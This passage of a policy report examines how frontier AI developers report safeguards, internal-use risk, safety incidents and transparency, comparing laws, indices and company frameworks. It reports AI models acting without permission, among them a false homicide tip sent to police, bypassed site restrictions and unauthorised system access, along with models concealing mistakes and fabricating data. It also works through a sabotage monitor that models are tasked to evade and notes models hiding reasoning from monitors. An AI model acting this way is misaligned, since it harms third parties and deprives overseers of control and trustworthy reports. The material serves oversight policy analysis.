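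The compromise works only if reviewers get enough access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often have too little of all three. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A reviewer's statement should therefore list what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and which of the company's claims it covers.

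## Reporting safeguards, remaining risk, internal use and incidents

When tests show that a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system, the developer has to explain why the model is still safe enough to use. Most of that explanation concerns safeguards. Almost any safeguard sounds reassuring in a list, so readers need to know how well each one works and what it doesn't cover.

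### From a safeguard to a judgement of remaining risk

Suppose a developer uses its new model to write code for its own training software, and a second AI model checks every change for signs of sabotage. The developer could report this in one line: "We monitor internal coding for sabotage." A more useful entry would cover:

1. What the monitor is meant to stop: harmful changes that the model slips into the training software. It isn't meant to stop an employee who makes the same changes by hand.
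2. How the developer tested it: engineers told a copy of the model to hide harmful code from the monitor, and collected 1,000 attempts.
3. How often it failed: it missed 70 of the attempts, or 7%, and raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless changes.
4. What is left: the developer's estimate of how much sabotage could still get through, and how much damage it could do.
5. Who accepted it: the person who decided that this was tolerable, the date, and any objections from colleagues.

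An estimate of the remaining risk has to include more than the 7% of sabotage attempts the monitor misses, because staff may not have time to check every alarm. If the model makes 200,000 harmless changes a month, the monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms. If staff can check only 60% of all alarms and pick them at random, the share of sabotage attempts that a person reviews falls from 93% to about 56%.

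A second safeguard helps, but perhaps less than it seems. Suppose engineers also review every change and miss 20% of the harmful ones. If the two checks fail independently, only 1.4% of harmful changes get past both. But a change subtle enough to fool the monitor may well fool a person too, and if engineers missed everything the monitor missed, 7% would still get through. A company that multiplies its failure rates together should explain why it thinks the failures are independent.

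The remaining risk also depends on how likely the model is to attempt sabotage. Tests can't determine this, so someone has to make a judgement. The EU Code requires companies to justify in detail why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law doesn't require the release report to name who made the decision.

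### Lists of measures and argued risk reports

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It cites company documents that range from general promises to detailed arguments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states that safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside or outside the company and misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind's framework gives examples of measures for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Both documents are policies, so it would be unfair to expect test results in them. But if a developer repeated such statements in a report on a particular model, readers would learn only what the developer hoped its safeguards would do.

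Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models of summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report is organised around this claim, which evidence could contradict. Anthropic called this risk "sabotage risk" and excluded threats in which people who intend harm, such as terrorists, play a central role. Readers therefore know what the evidence is supposed to prove.

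Later Anthropic documents give more of the argument, including parts that weaken it. According to Delaney and colleagues, the company's February 2026 risk report describes training some models to misbehave, including overt saboteurs and deceptive models, to check whether its monitoring would catch them. In the same report, Anthropic concedes that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had achieved. In April, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained Claude Mythos Preview against its written reasoning. Such training can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. Anthropic said it was uncertain how far the accident had affected the model's reasoning, which is a reason to put less trust in any monitor that relies on that reasoning.

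OpenAI's September 2026 overview of GPT-6 Astra does more than list safeguards, but it doesn't make a complete argument about the remaining risk. Its admission that Astra-class models could evade monitors is more useful than a statement that monitors exist. To judge that risk, readers would also need to know which other safeguards would catch a model that evaded the monitors.

A company that argues for a conclusion in its report chooses which arguments to present, and a long report can be persuasive but wrong. IAPS therefore recommends that companies include the strongest counterarguments to their conclusions and give reasons for leaving out any evidence. METR gave such a reason in its assessment of GPT-5, saying that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act on its own.

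### Why a report at release comes too late

Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. A system card published at launch can describe this internal use, but by then it is too late for outsiders to influence it. Some models may never be released, so they would have no launch system card.

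Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Staff sometimes work with versions that have no refusal training or filters, and a model that helps with research may have access to the company's code, training systems and model weights. For example, a misaligned model could corrupt the data used to train its successor, and the damage might not show up until much later.

SB 53's release report doesn't solve this problem. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally for as long as it likes without publishing a release report. The law deals with internal use separately, as do New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code:

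| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, in nearly the same words | Arguably; the Code counts a company's own use, but the AI Act is less clear |
| What must the company plan for? | Catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | The same | Insider threats, including models that steal their own weights or commit sabotage |
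| What does the regulator receive? | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | An account of how the company uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and of its security measures |
| When? | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | As part of the Model Report |

California's summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and only large developers have to send them. A company that doesn't want to report every three months can choose another reasonable schedule and tell Cal OES in writing. The law doesn't expressly require Cal OES to approve the schedule. Companies file through an online portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

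The law specifies very little about what the summaries must contain. It requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company can submit very little if it has done little assessment, although its framework must describe how it assesses this risk. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. This confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be candid, but it leaves the Office as the only outside reader, and the law doesn't require the Office to publish anything about what it learns.

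### The IAPS format

The IAPS guide proposes one format for internal-use reports that would suit all three sets of rules. It covers two kinds of threat, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee or contractor who abuses access. For each, the company presents evidence on means, motive and opportunity, much as a detective might:

| | A misbehaving model | A malicious insider |
|---|---|---|
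| Means | Scores on research, coding and hacking tests; whether the model can hide its reasoning | How much more the internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do |
| Motive | Behaviour when the model seems to be unobserved; cases of cheating on tasks; past misbehaviour | Background checks; violations of security rules; numbers of people flagged as possible risks |
| Opportunity | What the model can access and change; how well monitors catch planted misbehaviour | How many people have each level of access; whether the company logs what they do |

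The argument that a model lacks the means to do harm weakens as models improve. The argument that it lacks the opportunity needs repeated testing, since a capable model may find ways around the controls. IAPS expects companies to rely increasingly on evidence about motive, which is the hardest to measure because some models behave well only when their inputs suggest they are being observed.

A developer would decide when to report by working through three questions:

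1. Is the system riskier than anything the company has already released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If not, the format requires nothing beyond the company's existing legal duties.
2. Has something undermined the previous safety argument, such as a jump in capability or a serious unforeseen incident? If so, the company updates its argument within 14 days.
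3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, it files a quarterly report, which can be short if little has changed.

The quarterly report is meant to account for gradual change. Developers constantly alter internal models, and many small improvements can add up to a much riskier system even if no single one seems to require a new report.

Companies would send the evidence on insiders to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because describing how a company watches its staff could help someone avoid being caught. They could publish a redacted summary of the rest. The guide refers companies to STREAM for chemical and biological tests.

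IAPS acknowledges that the format requires much more than SB 53 does. A company could use the same evidence for its California and New York summaries and the internal-use part of its EU Model Report. The EU report would still need to cover other risks, and California's computing threshold could cover a model that the first question excludes. IAPS recommends at least a brief report in that case.

The format requires a company to show only that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI, which doesn't guarantee that the use is safe. The test is practical because the company can't be responsible for risks that already exist. But it gets easier to pass whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model, so a company could pass every quarter while the total risk kept rising.

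Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a shorter set of questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Several call for specific answers, such as how long models usually work without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A regulator could compare these answers across companies more easily than two long arguments about motive.

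Charnock and colleagues also consider what companies could lose by answering, since rivals might speed up their internal research if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to its own. They suggest giving such figures to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements, and publishing only a general summary. Anthropic has already published one figure of this kind, an average fourfold increase in productivity among staff using Mythos Preview.

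### Changes and incidents after release

A judgement of remaining risk can go out of date as soon as the company changes a safeguard, as Anthropic did when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology blocks in August. SB 53 requires a new release report only for a new or substantially modified model, and a company might argue that changing a separate filter doesn't modify the model. A careful developer would update the system card anyway, adding the date, the reason for the change and new test results.

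SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four situations:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

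Only the last of these can apply before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would apparently not have to report the theft under these rules. The law's whistleblower section defines the same term more broadly, to include weight theft that causes loss of property.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form need only include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later, so it doesn't need to finish investigating first. Members of the public can report incidents too.

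The reports are exempt from the public records law, so the public won't see them. Instead, the Office must publish anonymised totals every year. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first.

OpenAI has promised to disclose more than this. On September 16, two months after its agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a test, it published six reports of unexpected behaviour during training or evaluation. In some cases, models had tried to conceal mistakes, fabricated data or acted without permission. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI's new framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*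 (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The framework's categories depend on what the model did, not on whether anyone got hurt, so they can catch warning signs that SB 53 misses, but the framework is voluntary.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May by the industry body, separates three activities that people often confuse:

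- Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments about threats and weaknesses. It is usually voluntary and depends on trust.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event. The law usually requires it, and the information flows one way.
- Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it. The company's own staff usually lead it while the incident is still going on.

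The distinction matters because a rule designed for one purpose can interfere with another. If a company had to file a legal report whenever it warned its rivals about a near miss, it might stop warning them. Reporting an incident also doesn't contain it unless somebody has the staff and authority to act on the report.

The Forum wants mandatory reporting to have narrow, precise definitions, and prefers to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. If companies had to report every odd thing a model did, officials might overlook the dangerous cases. But the Forum's members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would have to file the reports, so they have an obvious interest in narrow definitions. Voluntary sharing can also leave out the people affected. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, members share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but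 so far only with one another.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, filling in a form indicating that it might have information about the case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

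*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after it was sent. The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about it. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them.

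Two days later, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and gotten around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also cut live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

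No AI reporting rule seems to have required Anthropic to tell the police or the public about the tip:

- SB 53's incident rules didn't fit. Nobody died or got hurt, and the model misled the police, not its developer. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the law's computing threshold, in which case reporting would be voluntary even for a serious incident.
- SB 53's internal-use summaries cover only assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have mentioned the tip in one as a warning sign, but the law didn't specifically require it.
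- The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, and Pennsylvania isn't among the three states with such a law.
- The EU Code's reporting duty covers only serious incidents, and a tip that ended up in an American spam folder would probably not qualify.

The voluntary schemes would have done somewhat better. OpenAI's framework covers unauthorised actions, so it might have applied if the model had been OpenAI's. The IAPS format calls for companies to report misbehaviour even when it seems minor, but it focuses on systems riskier than those already released, and Haiku 4.5 was already public. Charnock and colleagues include public models that a company uses for sensitive internal work, such as generating training data, which may describe Claude's task. But their questions are about how a company monitors and responds to misbehaviour, so the answers might not include this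 tip.

A stricter deadline wouldn't have helped much either, because SB 53's 15 days begin only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a hacking test in January 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in the summer and found three such incidents, but the search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found the January incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

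Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier the company has built to block a model's attempts to escape a test environment, end the task and alert a person. To judge whether this will shorten the delays, outsiders would need to know how many planted escape attempts the classifier catches, and whether it would detect a model filling in a form on a website it was allowed to visit.

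## How alike companies' reports have become, and why

Most of the pledges and laws call for similar documents, but companies could still fill them with very different things. The longest-running measure of what companies disclose is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model.)

### A hundred yes-or-no indicators

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets one point for each one it meets. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the company's main model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release. All count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for revealing what the model cost to build.

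Wan and colleagues invited companies to submit a report addressing every indicator. For six companies that didn't, the team gathered public information, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

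The index's average score was 37 across 10 developers in October 2023, 58 across 14 in May 2024, and 40.69 across 13 in December 2025 (given as 40 in the paper's abstract). In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest score so far. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was second with 72, and AI21 Labs was third with 66. xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, tied for last with 14. The team had apparently not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026.

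The 2025 paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). The higher scores are probably right, because only they produce the paper's stated average.

### Did companies really become more secretive?

The team announced the 2025 results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The fall from 58 to about 41 doesn't by itself prove that transparency declined, because the team had also changed the indicators.

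The first two editions of the index used the same 100 indicators, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Only nine carried over unchanged to the 2025 edition, which added 55 new indicators and made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Some indicators became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to improve.

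Suppose a company met 58 indicators in 2024, and the team then replaces 20 of those with 20 harder ones, of which the company meets 5. Its new score is 58 − 20 + 5 = 43, a loss of 15 points, even though it publishes exactly what it did before. The real average fell by 17 points, only 2 more than in this example.

The way the team collected information also changed. In 2024, every participating company wrote its own report, and these reports disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of invited companies agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while the others averaged 25. Part of this gap is probably because secretive companies are less willing to write reports, but companies can also answer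 questions about themselves that outsiders can't. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may partly explain why its score fell from 55 to 18.

Some of the decline is real, though. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower the second time, and some withheld facts they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. These examples don't show how much less open the industry became overall.

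### Two other ways to grade a company

The AI Transparency Atlas, which Mamirov and colleagues built with three language models as graders, gives more weight to safety. Safety evaluations count for 25% of the total and severe risks for 20%. Training data counts for 15%, and hardware, software and energy together for 5%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on both their safety practices and what they disclose about them. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, weighting the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

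| | Wan and colleagues | Mamirov and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | 13 companies | 50 models | 9 companies |
| Graders | Two researchers per indicator | Three language models | Seven experts |
| Best results | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, about 80% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Worst results | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Some smaller providers, about 40% | Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, F |

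xAI is near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of the other two. The weights explain much of this. A company could publish nothing about its data, hardware, software or energy use and still score 80% in the Atlas, whereas the Stanford index has 34 indicators on the making of the model. xAI met at most three of them. The Stanford team also scored Grok 3, while Mamirov's team reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1, which cover refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. The institute's experts gave xAI an F mainly for its conduct. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking the company's risk thresholds to its decisions about release.

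Each method is open to objections. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel agreed on a C+ or was split. A small difference in score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would apparently have kept it at C+. The indicators include answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, but a company could be completely open about its models without doing either. However, experts can notice that a published threshold has no consequences, which a yes-or-no indicator could easily miss.

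Under the Stanford method, a company that doesn't have a piece of information can earn the point by saying so and naming whoever does. This is fair to a company that rents its computers and can't measure their energy use, but the public still doesn't get the figure.

Despite these differences, the Stanford index and the institute both rank Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the top three of the eight companies they have in common.

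### How similar the largest companies are

Five of the companies in the Stanford index belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Their scores have moved closer together:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 42 | 19 | 15 |

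Most of that change came from Amazon catching up. Without Amazon, the gap was 18 points in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, with no clear trend. The gap across all companies in the index grew from 42 points to 81, mainly because IBM scored so high.

Companies with similar totals can also disclose different things, so Wan and colleagues counted how many of the 100 indicators each pair of companies scored the same on. OpenAI and Anthropic matched on 85, whereas two companies with their totals would match on only about 51 if they chose what to disclose at random. Anthropic met 33 of the 35 indicators that OpenAI met, plus 13 others. Amazon and Google matched on 82. Meta matched each of the other four on 68 or fewer.

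Two companies may match on many indicators only because both disclose little. Midjourney and xAI matched on 88 of the 100 indicators, but each scored 14, so they had to match on at least 72.

The largest companies are alike partly in what they withhold. OpenAI and Anthropic each met at most three of the 34 indicators on how they made their models. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same sentence about protecting proprietary information. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. All 13 companies published terms of use and a change log, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data.

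Companies' model and system cards still differ in emphasis. When Mamirov and colleagues compared five recent ones, OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety testing, including work by several outside organisations. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 was the most detailed on the system as a whole and included an assessment of the model's welfare. Meta's documents for Llama 4 put more emphasis on the model's environmental footprint.

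### Twelve safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to compare than system cards because they cover fewer subjects. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) looked for nine elements in the frameworks of 12 companies:

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
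| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

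The three elements that every framework has are also the easiest to promise in general terms. A company can commit to oversight without saying who will do it. Conditions for halting development could cost a company far more, and a third of the frameworks don't have them.

The frameworks agree more on which dangers matter most. Eleven of the 12 mention biological or chemical weapons. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, concentrates instead on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Six frameworks cover AI that automates AI research, but only two, Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's, cover manipulation.

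Even companies that cover the same danger can set very different thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level for biological risk depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If several public models already gave the same dangerous advice, a new one might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with what it would be in a world without generative AI, which is closer to OpenAI's approach.

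METR's comparison describes the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Companies have since changed some of them. Anthropic, for example, has replaced the version METR used.

### Copying the first company, or keeping a pledge

METR proposed such a framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed frameworks by August 2024, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) made an earlier comparison. All three companies had published theirs before the Seoul summit in May 2024, so the pledge made there can't explain why those frameworks were alike. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have copied Anthropic, or all three may have drawn on METR's proposal.

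The pledge better explains why nine more companies, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, had published frameworks by December 2025. The signatories had promised to publish one and already had three examples to imitate. Some might have published anyway, since customers and regulators were also asking about safety, but so many frameworks in so many countries would be a surprising coincidence without the pledge.

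Companies seem to have adopted the pledge's format more widely than its commitments. A quarter of the frameworks in METR's comparison have no conditions for halting deployment, which the pledge called for in extreme cases.

Companies may also copy each other when they weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Once one company has done this, its rivals have less reason to keep a stricter promise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. An AI system did the first round of classification, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact figure is uncertain. The figure also shows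 only the direction of change, and companies could be moving in the same direction because they face the same competition rather than because they copy each other.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's six members at the time of METR's 2025 comparison were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their frameworks contain every element on METR's list, except that Amazon's lacks conditions for halting development. The frameworks of the other six companies in the comparison contain two-thirds of the elements on average.

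The Forum probably helped to create this common vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Forum report on risk categories and thresholds for safety frameworks. However, three members had frameworks before that report came out, and G42, which isn't a member, has a framework with all nine elements.

There is less evidence that the Forum influences what its members disclose about their models. Wan and colleagues considered this possibility and knew of no evidence for it. Google told them that it endorsed the Forum's method for calculating training computation but wouldn't publish the result. Meta is also a member, but after allowing for chance, its disclosures were about as similar to those of Alibaba, a Chinese non-member, as to Google's. The members with similar reports are rich American companies with similar products, lawyers and critics, so their reports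 might well have been similar without the Forum.

### Rankings

Rishi Bommasani, one of the leaders of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped comparing companies would motivate them to disclose more. This seemed to work at first. All six companies that appear in every edition raised their scores between 2023 and 2024, partly by publishing new information for the index.

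Some of the similarity also comes from the index itself. In 2025 its team gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and almost every answer from IBM followed the example's format. That makes the answers easier to compare.

By 2025 the index had become less influential. All six companies' scores fell, though partly because the indicators were stricter. Seven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part. One said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A ranking probably influences companies most when they expect to do well in it. IBM can advertise its score of 95, but Microsoft may have seen little to gain from taking part.

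### Business customers

Companies that buy AI for their own products take on some of its risks, so they have good reason to ask where a model's data came from. The 2025 scores fit this explanation. The four companies that Wan and colleagues classed as selling mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points. The seven that also had a consumer app averaged 30, and the two that sold mainly to consumers averaged about 23.

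All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores, but so did Google, Meta and OpenAI, which averaged only 36. Selling to businesses doesn't guarantee openness, since Amazon scored only 39. One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that serve businesses.

Customer demand explains why IBM reveals more than OpenAI, but not why OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports resemble each other. It may even make reports less alike. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published system cards about catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, while companies selling agent platforms to businesses mostly wrote about legal compliance and data security. A bank choosing software to handle its customers' records probably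 cares more about compliance and security than about biological weapons.

### Laws that match existing practice

For the most part, companies were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to, so shared legal requirements are probably not the main reason their reports are alike. A passage of SB 53 reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules, describes publishing frameworks as a best practice that major developers had "already voluntarily established". It adds that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

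CSIS also found that, among the bills it studied, modest ones that matched what the industry was already doing became law, while the most demanding ones failed. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have stopped companies from releasing models that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed that provision before the bill became law. After California passed SB 53, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect".

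CSIS attributes the similarity between American state rules and Europe's to "coevolution" rather than simple copying, because the same people often worked on several sets of rules. Bommasani, for instance, co-wrote the California report on frontier AI and was a vice chair of the group that drafted the transparency part of the EU Code. He also helps lead the Stanford index, whose indicators on training data deliberately follow the EU's template. Any overlap between the disclosures in the index and those in the laws is therefore weak evidence that they are the right ones.

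Laws written to match existing practice can't have created it, but they can preserve it and spread it to companies that lag behind, and this seems to be happening. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers harmful manipulation, which the EU Code lists as a systemic risk. Anthropic promises in a separate compliance framework to explain material changes within 30 days, and Zhu found that the wording follows California's law almost exactly.

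Imitation and the Seoul pledge explain better than the law how companies' frameworks became alike, but the law now helps keep them that way. The legal minimum reflects what the early companies were willing to do in 2023 and 2024, so a newcomer that copies it closely will have a framework much like theirs, with the same omissions.

### Pressure or choice?

Wan and colleagues explain the 2025 scores in two ways that don't fit together easily. They suggest that the large Forum members score in the middle because these companies want to avoid embarrassingly low scores but gain little from high ones. Elsewhere they conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because companies under the same conditions behave so differently. For example, IBM met all 34 indicators on how it made its model, while Midjourney and Mistral met none.

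The first explanation is a guess about motives, and some evidence goes against it. A company anxious to avoid a low score is unlikely to have let its score fall from 60 to 31, as Meta did. Anthropic gave up an easy way to gain points when it stopped writing its own report, although it still discussed its scores with the team at length. Large companies with similar businesses could also have reached similar scores without thinking about the index.

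The second explanation understates how much more some companies stand to lose from disclosure than others. IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million, and Writer put the total for its model at $7 million to $8 million. Neither was competing to build the world's most capable model, so they probably had less to lose by disclosing. The companies whose models probably used the most computing power were also the most secretive about how much they used. Differences that seem to reflect companies' priorities may therefore partly reflect what each stands to lose.

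Both explanations can be partly right. Legal duties and ordinary business needs would explain why every company publishes terms of use, and competition would explain why the largest ones reveal so little about training. Companies still have a lot of choice within those limits. Anthropic met 11 more indicators than OpenAI, although the two compete for many of the same customers.

The EU's public summaries of training data offer a better test, because all companies must fill in the same template. If legal pressure mattered most, the summaries should be about equally informative. But the first five that Blankvoort and colleagues graded varied widely in transparency. Five is a small sample, and the company with the lowest score may not have meant its document as an EU summary, but the range suggests that companies' choices still matter a great deal even when the law requires them to use the same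 template.

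## Checking from public records whether a pledge was kept

Companies have the most freedom over voluntary commitments because often nobody is responsible for checking them. The White House, for example, set up no system for monitoring its 2023 pledge. Outsiders who want to know whether a company kept its word have to rely mostly on what the company has published.

### How to run a check

One part of the White House pledge concerns rewards for outsiders who find flaws. A check of that promise could go as follows:

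1. **Split the promise into parts that are each true or false.** This one has two. The company should offer bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, and it should include AI systems in any bounty programme it already runs.
2. **Decide what counts as evidence before looking for it.** Programme rules that list the company's AI models would count. A blog post about how much it values security researchers wouldn't.
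3. **Search the record.** Look through reports, policies and product pages, and save a dated copy of each, since companies move and delete pages.
4. **Let the company reply.** It may know of a document that the search missed.
5. **Choose a finding that the evidence supports.** At least five are possible:

| Finding | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Kept | Public evidence shows that the company did what it promised |
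| Broken | Public evidence shows that it didn't |
| No evidence | The company may have acted in private |
| Didn't apply | The promise covers something the company doesn't do |
| Unclear | The wording has two reasonable readings that lead to different findings |

People most often confuse "broken" with "no evidence". A company that promised to guard its model weights may be guarding them well even if it has published nothing about how. But if it promised to publish a report by a certain date and had not done so by then, the missing report is evidence that it broke the promise.

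### The White House commitments after 17 months

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies that had signed the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, and wrote criteria for meeting each one. For "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

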